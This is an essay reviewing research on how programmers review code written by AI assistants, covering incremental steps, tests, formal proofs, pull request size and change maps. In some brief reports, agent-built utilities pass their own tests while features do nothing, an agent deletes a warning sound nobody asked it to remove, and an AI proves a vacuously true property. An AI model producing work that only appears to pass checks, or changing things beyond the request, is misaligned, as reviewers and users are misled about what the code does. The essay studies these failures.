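In the first experiment, 82 students from a data structures course each used either one technique or a baseline that only showed the code with an explanation. After four tasks with AI, they solved two similar tasks without it. In the second experiment, 42 students each used the baseline and improved versions of the two techniques in turn, then filled in missing lines of code without AI.

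| Technique | Later score without AI, first experiment | Later score without AI, second experiment | Time with AI, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 31.5 | 57.6 | 7 min 51 s |
| Lead-and-Reveal | 58.3 | 55.0 | 14 min 17 s |
| Trace-and-Predict | 54.1 | 64.3 | 20 min 51 s |

Scores in the first experiment strongly favored both techniques, but the differences were not statistically significant, and each group had only 10 or 11 students. In the second, Lead-and-Reveal scored lowest, and again no difference in scores was significant. The baseline had also improved, since students could now hover over any line for an explanation, which may have narrowed the gap between it and the techniques.

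Kazemitabaar and colleagues still call Lead-and-Reveal the most effective technique, mainly because students' confidence matched their scores somewhat better with it. The correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.16 for the baseline and 0.15 for Trace-and-Predict. All three correlations are weak and give little support for a ranking. The added time is much clearer than the benefits. In the second experiment, Lead-and-Reveal took almost twice as long as the baseline, and Trace-and-Predict took more than two and a half times as long.

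Some of the techniques also annoyed students. One called typing over the code "extremely annoying". Finding inserted errors was the technique most like code review, and students who did it reported much more frustration than the baseline group (73 versus 47 out of 100). Several said the errors confused them. Students saw wrong code only in this technique, so we can't tell from the scores whether the other techniques would help anyone notice an assistant's mistakes.

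### Small steps and active steps

These experiments mix small steps with active steps, although a programmer can have one without the other. A small step contains little to read. An active step requires the programmer to produce something that could be wrong, such as a prediction, a decision or a line of code, before going on. Splitting a feature into testable increments makes the steps small without making them active.

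| | The programmer only approves | The programmer has to work something out |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps | Accepting increment after increment because the tests pass | Lead-and-Reveal, or the chatbot with its five-line snippets |
| Everything at once | One-shot generation | Trace-and-Predict |

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people catch mistakes in small pieces of code. Their 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks, each requiring a single function. Before submitting a function, participants had to make sure it passed automatic checks, which the instructions warned covered only basic functionality. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the checks but contained a defect. For instance, a billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

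Each of these tasks is about the size of a testable increment, with one function and a passing check, but people fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the required one, but many of these checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases, people produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't see what it meant. In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

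People who fixed the defect spent almost twice as long on the task as those who didn't (10.8 minutes against 5.8), and they went without typing for a larger share of that time. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. The pauses are consistent with reading and thinking, although a keyboard log can't confirm it. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, they checked no more often than before, but their success rate rose from 28% to 51%. Dissanayake and colleagues attribute this to participants aiming their checks better and reading the results better, though practice may also have helped.

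Another result is more worrying for long series of increments. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visibly failed task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people faced the latter case, so this is a hint at most. If it holds up, a programmer who has just accepted nineteen correct increments is poorly prepared to review the twentieth. Frequent contact with the assistant wasn't enough in the Trio experiment either.

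The opposite combination, in which the programmer works actively first and the assistant then generates a large piece of code all at once, did better in another experiment. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes Aporia, an assistant that asks yes-or-no questions about a feature before writing it. For a system that manages conference papers, it might ask whether authors should be able to see who reviewed their papers. Aporia adds each answer to a list of decisions and writes a set of tests for each one. When the programmer is satisfied with the list, they click once to have Aporia implement the whole plan.

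Fourteen students and professional engineers built one feature with Aporia and another with Claude Code, a coding agent that usually writes a plan for the user to approve. Both tools ran the same model, and each task lasted 25 minutes. Afterwards, without access to the code, participants described the rules their program followed. With Claude Code, 12.1% of the rules they described contradicted the code, versus 4.7% with Aporia (p < 0.001). One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the program let them open the PDF of any paper.

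This is a measure of comprehension, and such a false belief could easily lead a reviewer to approve a defect. Both tools delivered the code all at once, so smaller diffs can't explain the difference. It probably comes from making the decisions, since participants made about three times as many with Aporia. They could also consult the list while they worked, so part of the benefit may come from having a good summary to read. Kasibatla and colleagues did not count defects found in review, and their sample of 14 people was small.

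Programmers can still become passive during a step meant to engage them. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of Aporia's questions, and 11 of the 14 said they didn't always engage with the tests that either assistant produced. Yes-or-no questions are easy to answer without thinking, and that ease also attracted people who found open questions tiring. Asking for a prediction would make it harder to answer without thinking. For example, before opening the diff for the expiry rule, the programmer could write down what should happen to an order placed at midnight on a code's last day. But programmers might not keep doing this after the first few increments.

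### The trial that is missing

So far, no published randomised trial appears to have varied the size of a coding agent's steps and counted the defects people find in review. Kazemitabaar and colleagues varied the steps and counted missed mistakes, but they used short data analysis tasks and tools that predate current agents. Kasibatla and colleagues used a current agent but varied the questions, and Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects but kept the size of the tasks roughly constant.

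A trial to settle this question could assign participants to the four combinations in the table above. Everyone would build the discount feature with an agent, either in six increments or all at once. For each approach, half the participants would only approve the agent's work, and the other half would have to write down expected results before seeing any code. The software would have to enforce the assigned method, because some developers in Kumar and colleagues' study first tried the whole task at once and switched to smaller steps when that didn't work.

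The agent would give every participant the same prepared code, which would contain defects but pass all the tests. Participants would then meet the defects in the assistant's first draft, whereas those in Oertel and colleagues' experiment had already seen a correct version. One defect might be contained within a single increment. For example, the program might wrongly count shipping toward the €30 of goods that a discount code requires. A test with €20 of goods and €5 of shipping would still pass, but a customer with €27 of goods and the same shipping would get the discount by mistake. Another defect, such as the refund problem, would involve how the new feature interacts with the rest of the shop.

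The trial would need several measurements:

- The defects each person reports before handing over the feature, along with their false alarms and whether they approve it. This is the practical result, but it mixes better knowledge with having less to read at a time.
- A test a week later, on a corrected version of the feature. It could use the four kinds of question in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), which cover how to modify the code, what it does, what it produces for a given input and how it is structured.
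- A review in the same session of a new change to the feature, with new defects. Everyone would get the same diff, so any difference between the groups would have to come from what they had learned or how they had come to work.
- All the time spent, including prompting and waiting.

Two more groups would make the results easier to interpret. One would get the whole feature at once and be told to read for as long as the people working in increments had spent. If this group found just as many defects, the benefit of increments would come entirely from the extra time. The other group would join only for the final review, standing in for the second reviewer. Comparing it with the rest would show how much directing the agent helps people review its code.

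Such a trial would have to be larger than any of the experiments described here. Suppose people find about 40% of the defects, as they did in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, and differ moderately in ability. If each person faces eight defects, the trial would need roughly 200 people across the four main groups to reliably detect an improvement of 10 percentage points from smaller steps. But with eight defects in 600 lines, participants would soon expect planted defects everywhere. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment began to suspect this after failing a task, and checked more thoroughly from then on. With only two defects per person, which is closer to ordinary work, the trial would need about 500 people.

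## What tests tell a reviewer

Every increment of the discount feature ends with a test, so the programmer has to decide how much to trust a pass. A test is useful even before anyone runs it, because writing one makes a vague request precise. "Customers with a valid code get 10% off" doesn't specify whether the discount covers shipping, and an assistant may guess without saying so. The test for the second increment shows which choice was made, because it expects a total of €50 with shipping at full price. Anyone who runs the shop can confirm or reject that choice without reading code.

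### Questions before code

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built an assistant around such questions. TiCoder is old by the standards of this field and writes only one function at a time, but its procedure is easy to follow:

1. The user describes the function they want.
2. A language model drafts many versions of the function and many tests, which the user doesn't see yet.
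3. TiCoder runs every test on every version and picks the test that splits the versions most evenly.
4. The user says whether that test matches what they want. They can also reply that the question makes no sense, as with the square root of a negative number.
5. After a "yes", TiCoder discards every version that fails the test. After a "no", it discards every version that passes.
6. After a few rounds, the user receives the approved tests and the remaining versions, ranked by how many of the generated tests they pass.

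To pick a test in step 3, TiCoder groups the versions of the code by whether they pass or fail it, then divides the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger. Suppose the model drafts five versions of the function that calculates the shop's total. Three apply the discount only to the goods, and two also apply it to the shipping. If a test expects €50, three versions pass and two fail, so the test scores 2/3. If all five versions reject a made-up discount code, a test of that behaviour scores 0 because it can't separate them. The programmer therefore sees the €50 test first, and answering "yes" removes two versions.

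This procedure favours questions on which the drafts disagree. "Valid until 31 December" could include or exclude the last day. If all five drafts reject the code on 31 December, a test for that day scores 0, and the programmer will probably never see it. A mistake that every draft shares can therefore remain no matter how many questions the programmer answers correctly.

### A study of 15 programmers

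Fakhoury and colleagues gave 15 programmers from industry and universities three short Python tasks. Each task had five candidate functions, the same for everyone, and four of them had bugs. The programmers had to say which candidate, if any, was correct. They used a different assistant for each task. The first displayed all five candidates. The second began by showing two tests, and the programmers said whether each should pass. The third began by showing only the inputs of those tests, and the programmers gave the expected results. The second and third assistants then discarded the candidates that conflicted with the programmers' answers.

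| Assistant | Correct judgements | Average time | Mental load (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.40 | 5 min 28 s | 45 |
| Should this test pass? | 0.84 | 4 min 44 s | 28 |
| What should the result be? | 0.64 | 4 min 14 s | 30 |

People judged the code correctly about twice as often after answering yes-or-no questions (p = 0.001). The improvement with the third assistant was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in time. Both kinds of question significantly reduced the mental load people reported.

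The study's design helped TiCoder in two ways. The researchers chose tests that would each expose one or two of the buggy candidates, which an assistant can't guarantee in ordinary use. People who answered correctly also had only three or four functions left to judge, so even a random guess was more likely to be right, and some of the improvement must come from having less to read.

The third assistant did worse than the second partly because people gave wrong answers. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply an answer gave 3, the first number skipped inside the list. TiCoder treats the user's answer as correct, so this mistake removed the correct function and left only wrong ones.

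The yes-or-no question may have hidden the same misunderstanding. As Fakhoury and colleagues point out, people might not have objected if the assistant had proposed 3. In another task, though, everyone rejected both proposed results, which were wrong. Asking people for a prediction leads to more mistakes, but it can also reveal a misunderstanding if the assistant shows them that their prediction and the code disagree. TiCoder acted on the prediction without showing the disagreement.

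The researchers also simulated a user who always answers correctly. GPT-4's top suggestion was right on 67% of 427 short Python problems before the user answered any questions, and on 82% after one yes-or-no answer. Four more answers added only about two percentage points. Real users sometimes answer wrongly, so these figures are an upper limit.

### When the tests repeat the mistake

The more wrong changes the tests catch, the more confident a reviewer can be in a change that passes. In an invented example, 20% of 1,000 changes are wrong, and the tests never fail a correct change. In the first case, the tests catch 80% of the wrong changes. In the second, they catch only 30%, because the assistant misread the requests behind the wrong changes and wrote tests to match its misreading.

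| | Tests catch 80% | Tests catch 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct changes, which all pass | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong changes that fail | 160 | 60 |
| Wrong changes that pass | 40 | 140 |
| Wrong changes among those that pass | 40 / 840 = 4.8% | 140 / 940 = 14.9% |

If a share *w* of changes is wrong and the tests catch a share *c* of those, the share of passing changes that are wrong is *w*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *wc*). For example, if 20% of changes are wrong before testing, 4.8% of passing changes are wrong when the tests catch 80% of the wrong ones, and 14.9% when they catch 30%, but the reviewer sees the same passing result in both cases.

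Reading the code catches more defects in the second case. A reviewer who caught just under 40% of the defects that pass the tests, like the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, would find about 16 of the 40 in the first case and about 55 of the 140 in the second. These figures assume that the reviewer hasn't misread the request in the same way as the assistant, but a programmer who approved the assistant's plan without much thought may well have done so.

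The expiry rule shows how code and tests can contain the same mistake. Suppose the shop wants codes to work through their last day, but the assistant writes code that refuses them from the start of that day, along with a test that checks for that refusal. The test passes. Running it again won't reveal the mistake, but reading it might, because "given a code that ends today, when the customer enters it, then the total stays at €55" is easier to recognise as wrong than a comparison of two dates inside a function. The six tests planned earlier would all pass too, because the expiry test uses a code that ended yesterday.

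It probably also matters whether the assistant writes the tests before or after the code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites research in which language models wrote tests that were less accurate and caught fewer bugs when the prompt contained incorrect code. Writing the tests first keeps the assistant from copying a mistake from the code, but it doesn't correct a misreading the assistant already had.

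### One checklist item at a time

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) applied a method much like testable increments to whole programs. Coding agents rebuilt ten Linux utilities, such as the search tool grep, from their manuals. The agents turned each manual into a checklist of documented behaviours and wrote tests for every item before writing any code. They then implemented one item at a time, running the tests and fixing failures. Other agents audited the result. A human operator settled ambiguities in the manuals, but nobody had to follow each item as the agents built it.

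The agents' version of less, a program for paging through text, accepted and stored eleven options that it never used. These options remained after four rounds of audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some of the tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option changed anything. The shop could have the same problem if the test for the €30 minimum only checked that an administrator can save 30 in the settings.

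The agents' version of make, a tool that builds programs from their source code, passed all the tests the agents had written and went through more than 20 audits, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers found the gaps by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, and then needed about another week of implementation and debugging. These builds were more demanding than the agents' tests and didn't come from the same reading of the manual as the code. This is some evidence against the view that only a person who understands the code can find what is missing.

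The agents' versions did better on crashes. Shafique and colleagues used fuzz testing, which feeds a program large amounts of random input, and found 5 distinct crashes and hangs in the agents' versions, compared with 19 in the human-written originals. But an option that does nothing is unlikely to crash, so fuzz testing is a poor way to find missing features. The agents' version of tnftp, a file transfer program, avoided one crash partly because it silently discards any non-ASCII character, such as "é", typed at its prompt.

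Shafique and colleagues suggest adding a separate review of the tests, to distinguish those that check visible behaviour from those that only check that the program accepts an input. This could be a good use of a reviewer's limited time, because a test that would still pass if the feature did nothing is fairly easy to spot.

### An operator who couldn't read the code

Ferris and Bonilla studied a case in which reading all the code was never realistic. An operator with no formal software engineering training used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice, with scheduling, payroll and note-taking support. She could not have built it alone. The researchers interviewed her twice and examined six months of project records.

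She controlled the work at a few points. She approved or revised the plan for each feature. After the code passed the tests, a second agent reviewed it. She then tried the feature in a private copy of the system and decided whether it should go live. She also decided which lessons the agents would carry over into later sessions. The agents had no access to the real data.

"I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. She had the project's tests checked by recreating failures and confirming that the tests caught them. This goes further than watching a new test fail before writing the code, because it also works on tests that have passed for months. A programmer could do the same in the shop by removing the expiry rule and running all six tests. If they all still pass, none of them checks expiry.

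Several problems still got through, mostly in parts of the system that she couldn't see by trying it:

- Monitors for the backups confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. With this method, if 10 of 100 checks stop running and the other 90 pass, the pass rate is 100%.
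- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations.

Trying the features worked well for pages and workflows. For backups, she relied on one program to check another, and the resulting report was of little use to her unless she knew what had been measured. The reviewing agents also came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same kinds of problems.

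The researchers compared her accumulated checks with 84 items from security standards and US health privacy rules and found that the checks covered 69. That is a respectable share for someone without training, but it doesn't establish that the platform is secure, and the case includes no comparison with a team that did read its code. The case does suggest that a person who doesn't read code needs to know other things instead, such as what each check examines, whether it ran and what it would miss.

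### Knowing the behaviour without knowing the code

Tests can build knowledge of what a program should do. In the TiCoder study, some participants struggled with a task about the "increasing contiguous subsequence" of a list. One could only put the question clearly with an example, asking whether the list 1, 2, 4, 1 meant multiplying 1, 2 and 4. Participants whose assistant supplied tests found it easier to ask such questions. Fakhoury and colleagues think tests may help people form a mental model of the code, but they didn't measure what anyone knew afterwards. The lower mental load could also mean either that people thought more clearly or that they thought less.

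A shopkeeper could answer all six questions about discount codes correctly without knowing how the code works, or even which function compares the dates. Shafique and colleagues argue that new developers could maintain a program with almost no knowledge of its code by updating the agents' instructions, and they tried this on one of their utilities. Naur would have predicted trouble, because he thought the people who can change a program well are those who hold its theory. One updated utility isn't enough to show who is right.

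The tests for discount codes help a reviewer understand why the change exists, since each one shows a small part of its purpose. They don't help the reviewer understand the surrounding code, such as the code for refunds.

### Proofs in place of reading

A test covers one example, whereas a proof can cover every possible input. For example, the shop might want a proof that for every basket and every valid 10% code, the total is 90% of the price of the goods plus shipping. A formal proof derives such a statement, called a property, from a precise description of the program. A small program called a proof checker then checks each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. If the model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

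Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers took existing fuzz tests and restated the expected outcome of each as a property of the compiled program. The property is that, for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check built into the code). The work covered 239 such tests and took a few weeks, whereas until recently such proofs took experts years.

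The proofs exposed bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. One, listed in RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, was in an image decoder. It appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, a case that random testing is unlikely to hit.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes 180 million lines of proofs, which nobody will read. The reviewer's job is to judge the property being proved. Here, that property is only that the program never crashes, so a checkout that charges every customer €0 without crashing would satisfy it. The guarantee also assumes a single-threaded program on a modelled RISC-V processor (a particular chip design) with a fixed amount of memory.

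In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes discusses a compression program with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any data under 1 GB returns the original. The property is short enough for a reviewer to understand in a minute, but a pair of functions that leave the data unchanged would also satisfy it. The reviewer has to notice that the property doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller.

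Google DeepMind proved that the compiled encryption code of the messaging app Signal matches a full specification. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, this took millions of lines of proof, and an agent flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to review. That leaves people much less code to read, but the intended behaviour of this code is unusually well defined.

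A valid proof can still prove the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty, but their examples are concrete. They describe two ways a proof can go wrong like this. One is that a formal model may describe a different program from the one that will run. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it essentially reproduced one from the appendix of a well-known paper. That description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.

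The other problem is that the property may not express what people want. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from a test in which an AI had to formalise a false claim, that if 3^x = 5 then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct result is 9 × 5 = 45. The AI specified that *x* is a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the claim became true because it had no cases to cover. In the shop example, the equivalent would be a proof that the discount is correct for every basket with a negative price. A stricter checker can't fix this problem, which also arises when a test matches misread code.

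Even when software comes with formal proofs, people still have something to read. Anthropic's FlashProve, a system for proving which language model produced a given reply, comes with formal proofs about its own design. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) notes that somebody has to check by hand that the formal statements match the paper and the running code.

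Another experiment suggests how much it helps to know the right property. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 look for 21 known bugs, each of which broke some rule the software was supposed to follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports the results for the two best methods:

| Method | Model had to infer the rule | Researchers supplied the rule |
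|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Attempting an informal proof | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

The comparison exaggerates what a person could contribute, because the researchers knew which rule each bug broke. A reviewer would have to think of the rule without knowing there was a bug. Newer models also need less help. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the bugs by reviewing the code without the rules, although some of the older bugs may have been in its training data.

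Mathematicians now face a similar gap between being convinced by a proof and understanding it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, written as 17 million lines of checkable code. In Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich expects to be satisfied with the proof because the computer accepted it, but adds that he doesn't understand it yet. Mathematicians agreed long ago on what the hypothesis states, whereas somebody would have to write such a statement for a shop before any proof could start.

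For the refund problem, a suitable property would be that no series of orders and returns leaves a customer with more money than they started with. A proof of that one sentence would cover every discount the shop ever offers. A reviewer could write it without reading the refund function, but they would need to know that the shop gives refunds and think of them while reviewing a change to the checkout.

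## How the size and form of a change affect the reviewer

Once all six increments of the discount feature pass their tests, the programmer directing the assistant sends the work to a colleague, either as one pull request of 600 lines or as six of about 100 lines each. Splitting the work can help this second reviewer only by reducing how much they have to read at a time.

### One pull request or two

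The closest experiment, *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019), predates coding assistants. It had 28 participants: 12 professional developers, 6 PhD students and 10 master's students. They first added three features to JPacman, a Java version of an arcade game with about 3,000 lines of code, so that they would know the program a little. They then reviewed two changes to it on GitHub. One programmed an enemy's behaviour, and the other moved a method that all the enemies had into their common parent class.

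The two changes came to about 100 lines in seven files and contained three planted defects. A random half of the participants received both changes mixed together in one pull request, and the others received a separate pull request for each change.

| Measure | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found (of 42 possible) | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
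| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 13 min 51 s | 12 min 39 s | 0.66 |

Separating the changes didn't help people find more defects, but with 14 people in each group the estimate is rough. Judging by the spread of the scores, the true effect could be anywhere from each person finding 0.8 fewer of the three defects to finding 0.4 more, on average.

The drop in false alarms is the only significant result in the table, and it is weaker than it looks. The reported averages and spread imply that six people in the mixed group raised one false alarm each, compared with one person in the other group. Fisher's exact test, which suits counts this small, gives p = 0.08. The researchers also made at least six comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. If there were no real effects and the comparisons were independent, at least one of six would come out below 0.05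 about a quarter of the time.

There is a plausible explanation for a real effect, though. In the screen recordings, people with separate pull requests looked up related files more often than those with the mixed one. One reviewer of the mixed pull request objected that only one class used a certain method, when the surrounding code would have shown that other classes used it too. Half of the mixed group's false alarms came from reviewers who went straight from the purpose of the change to a verdict, without looking at the surrounding code. But the same shortcut also produced 8 of the group's 20 correct findings, so it wasn't simply a bad way to review.

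The two groups did equally well on four questions about the purpose of the changes. The questions were easy, such as whether the changes affected the panel of the game's user interface, so they are a poor measure of comprehension. Reviewers did notice that the changes were mixed, and one asked the author to "make different commit for these two features".

This evidence doesn't show what happens at 1,000 lines. Even the mixed pull request was about the size that Google's guide recommends, so the experiment compared a small change with two very small ones. A 14-minute review hardly tires anyone. At the same pace, 1,000 lines would take about two hours and twenty minutes, and many reviewers would probably start to skim long before the end.

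Splitting a larger change also has greater drawbacks. Reviewers with two pull requests took longer to get from their first defect to their second (a median of 6 min 15 s, against 3 min 42 s), which di Biase and colleagues attribute to switching between the pull requests. The timing covers only six people in each group, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.17), but a reviewer with ten pull requests would have to switch nine times. The increments of one feature also depend on each other more than the two changes to the game did. A reviewer has to know how the discount works to judge the €30 minimum, and the discount code came in an earlier pull request.

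### Evidence from larger changes

Tao and Kim (2015), in *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, found a benefit from splitting changes where di Biase and colleagues did not. Of the 453 changes they inspected from four open-source projects, 17% dealt with more than one issue, such as two unrelated bug fixes. They built a tool that splits such changes automatically. It groups changed lines if one affects the other, if they follow the same pattern (such as the same edit in five places), or if they only alter the formatting. For 54 of the 78 mixed changes, the tool produced exactly the division that three people had agreed on.

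In a user study, participants understood the divided changes significantly better than the originals, in a similar amount of time. Their better understanding doesn't show that they would have found more defects.

One of Tao and Kim's examples suggests that splitting a change could also help reviewers find defects. A developer of the build tool Ant renamed a parameter but left the old name in the line that used it. The change passed the project's tests, and the developer corrected the error soon afterwards. Tao and Kim's tool put those few lines in a separate group, where the mismatch is much easier to see.

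Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, did count defects, and in larger changes. Their 50 participants, 46 of them professional developers, reviewed three changes to a text editor and spent a median of 84 minutes on the experiment:

| Change | Lines displayed | Defects | Defects that span several parts of the code |
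|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging columns (small) | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| New search option | 233 | 10 | 3 |
| Moving file tasks to a new interface | 490 | 9 | 2 |

Reviewers were significantly more effective on the small change. Because the larger changes might have contained harder defects, the researchers based their formal test on calls that pass their arguments in the wrong order, a type of defect that occurred in both sizes of change.

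Size wasn't the only difference, however. Everybody reviewed the small change first, when they were fresh but also new to the code. The larger changes were also more complex, and Baum and colleagues did not try to separate complexity from length. Most importantly, nobody reviewed a large change that had been split into parts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reviewers miss a larger share of the defects in a big change, but weaker evidence that splitting the change would help them catch those defects.

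Splitting a 600-line change probably helps the second reviewer, because the results in both of these studies favour smaller pieces, but how much it helps is unknown.

### Faults between increments

Splitting can also hide a defect. Suppose the fourth increment, which lets each customer use a code once, adds these lines after the checkout saves an order:

```diff
  save(order)
+ if order.code:
+     mark_used(order.customer, order.code)
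```

The checkout has already dropped unknown and expired codes by this point, so every order that still has a code has received a discount. The lines are correct. The fifth increment then adds the €30 minimum:

```diff
  def discount(goods, code):
+     if goods < 30:
+         return 0
      return goods * 0.10
```

These lines also look correct, but they can use up a customer's valid code on a €20 order even though the customer pays the full €25 including shipping. When the customer comes back the next week to buy €50 of goods, the checkout rejects the code.

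All six tests pass. The test for increment 4 places two orders that are both large enough to qualify, and the test for increment 5 places only one order. To expose the fault, a test would have to place the €20 order and then the €50 order with the same code, and check that the second total is €50.

Both halves of this fault are in new code, whereas the refund problem involves old code that the feature never touches. A reviewer of the 600-line version has both halves in front of them, though they may well miss the fault among everything else. A reviewer of increment 5 alone doesn't see the line that marks the code as used. They may remember it if they reviewed increment 4 earlier, but a different colleague won't have seen it. Tao and Kim's tool would probably separate these lines too, because neither addition calculates anything that the other uses.

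Baum and colleagues call defects of this sort "delocalized", meaning that a reviewer can find them only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. In their study, participants with more working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while processing it, tended to find more delocalized defects, though the association was only moderate. Working memory had almost no association with finding other defects. These reviewers had all the necessary code on one page, and the task is presumably harder when the code is spread over two pull requests and several days.

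Baum and others theorized that reviewers should see related parts of a change as close together as possible, ideally on the same screen. A later experiment compared different orders for showing the parts, and its results tended to support the theory but were too uncertain to confirm it.

Whether splitting pays off depends on how common these faults are. Let *b* be the share of defects that lie between increments. Suppose splitting raises the chance of finding any other defect by *g* percentage points and lowers the chance of finding one of these by *l* points. Reviewers then find more defects overall if

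(1 − *b*) × *g* > *b* × *l*, or equivalently *b* < *g* / (*g* + *l*).

For example, if splitting gains 10 points on ordinary defects and loses 30 on those between increments, it is a net gain as long as fewer than a quarter of all defects lie between increments. Six of the 22 defects in Baum and colleagues' experiment were delocalized, which is just over a quarter. But the researchers planted most of the defects and chose the mixture, so this proportion doesn't estimate how often such defects occur in practice, let alone in generated code.

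As a low-effort precaution, a reviewer could review the increments separately and then read the combined diff once, looking only for rules that use or change the same information. In the shop, for example, the once-per-customer rule and the €30 minimum both affect what happens to an order with a code. None of these experiments tested such a final reading.

### Extending code that someone else wrote with AI

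Generated code could also be harder to review because of how it is written. In the web game experiment, participants who used the agent had longer programs and knew them less well. If assistants tend to produce bloated or confusing code, reviewers will struggle with it however the author divides the change.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily people could build on code that others had written with an AI assistant. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, the other 75 each received one of the finished solutions at random and developed it further without AI.

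In the second phase, neither the time people took nor the quality of the code they produced differed significantly. Borg and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which estimates how probable effects of different sizes are. It suggested that any benefit of earlier AI use was small at most and highly uncertain. There were signs that people produced slightly better code when the original author habitually used AI.

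The researchers could still have missed a moderate harm. They wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.66 standard deviations, a 57% chance for a difference of 0.5 and a 17% chance for 0.2. The times were also noisy. Nearly half of all participants did not finish in one uninterrupted session, so the researchers replaced many recorded times with the participants' own estimates.

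Their main measure of quality was CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that drops when code contains features known to make it hard to follow, such as deeply nested conditions. Borg works for CodeScene, which makes CodeHealth. That is a reason to want other measures too, although it's hard to see how this connection would favour either group.

A person has to understand at least part of a program before adding to it, so the lack of a visible difference is some evidence that AI-assisted code isn't unusually hard to read. But extending code isn't the same as reviewing it, and we can't tell from this result whether people would notice errors in AI-assisted code, because only solutions that passed the acceptance tests went on to the second phase.

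The experiment also ran from October 2024 to January 2025, before most developers had coding agents. Its participants wrote their code with an assistant's help and presumably shaped much of it themselves. Borg and colleagues cite a less reassuring study by He and others (2026), who followed 806 GitHub projects and found that code complexity and automated warnings rose substantially after the projects adopted Cursor. Both findings may be right, because a single feature written with AI can be readable, but a program can become hard to read when developers spend months adding such features faster than anyone tidies the code.

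### Maps of what an agent changed

An ordinary diff shows changes file by file, which works less well as the number of files grows. Two groups of researchers have tried giving programmers a map of the changes instead.

*Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that draws the parts of a program as boxes and their connections as arrows. After an agent edits the code, the tool marks what has been added, modified or removed since the previous version. The user can start with the whole system and the outside services it depends on, then zoom in to individual components.

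Twelve people who regularly use coding agents tried it on their own projects for a week. Several noticed things that they might otherwise have missed:

- One had asked for an Android app to be made "more robust". A "-1" on the map revealed that the agent had also removed a sound that warned users.
- Another had asked an agent to break up a web app into modules. The map showed no new parts at all, which made the developer suspicious before running the code. It turned out to be broken.
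- A third used the map to get an overview of a collaborator's large pull request before choosing what to read closely, which is the second reviewer's situation.

These anecdotes are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group and didn't count what people missed. An ordinary diff would also have shown the deleted sound, and the developer might have spotted it there. Ten of the twelve said that Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding, while only two said it increased their trust in the agent. Sahni and colleagues consider this the right balance. But in the data analysis experiment, people felt more in control without clearly making fewer mistakes.

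Another weakness in the design is that Rasoi draws the map from a description that the developer's coding agent produces. If the agent misunderstands how two parts of the program are connected, it could change the code wrongly and make the same mistake in the description, which would then appear in the map.

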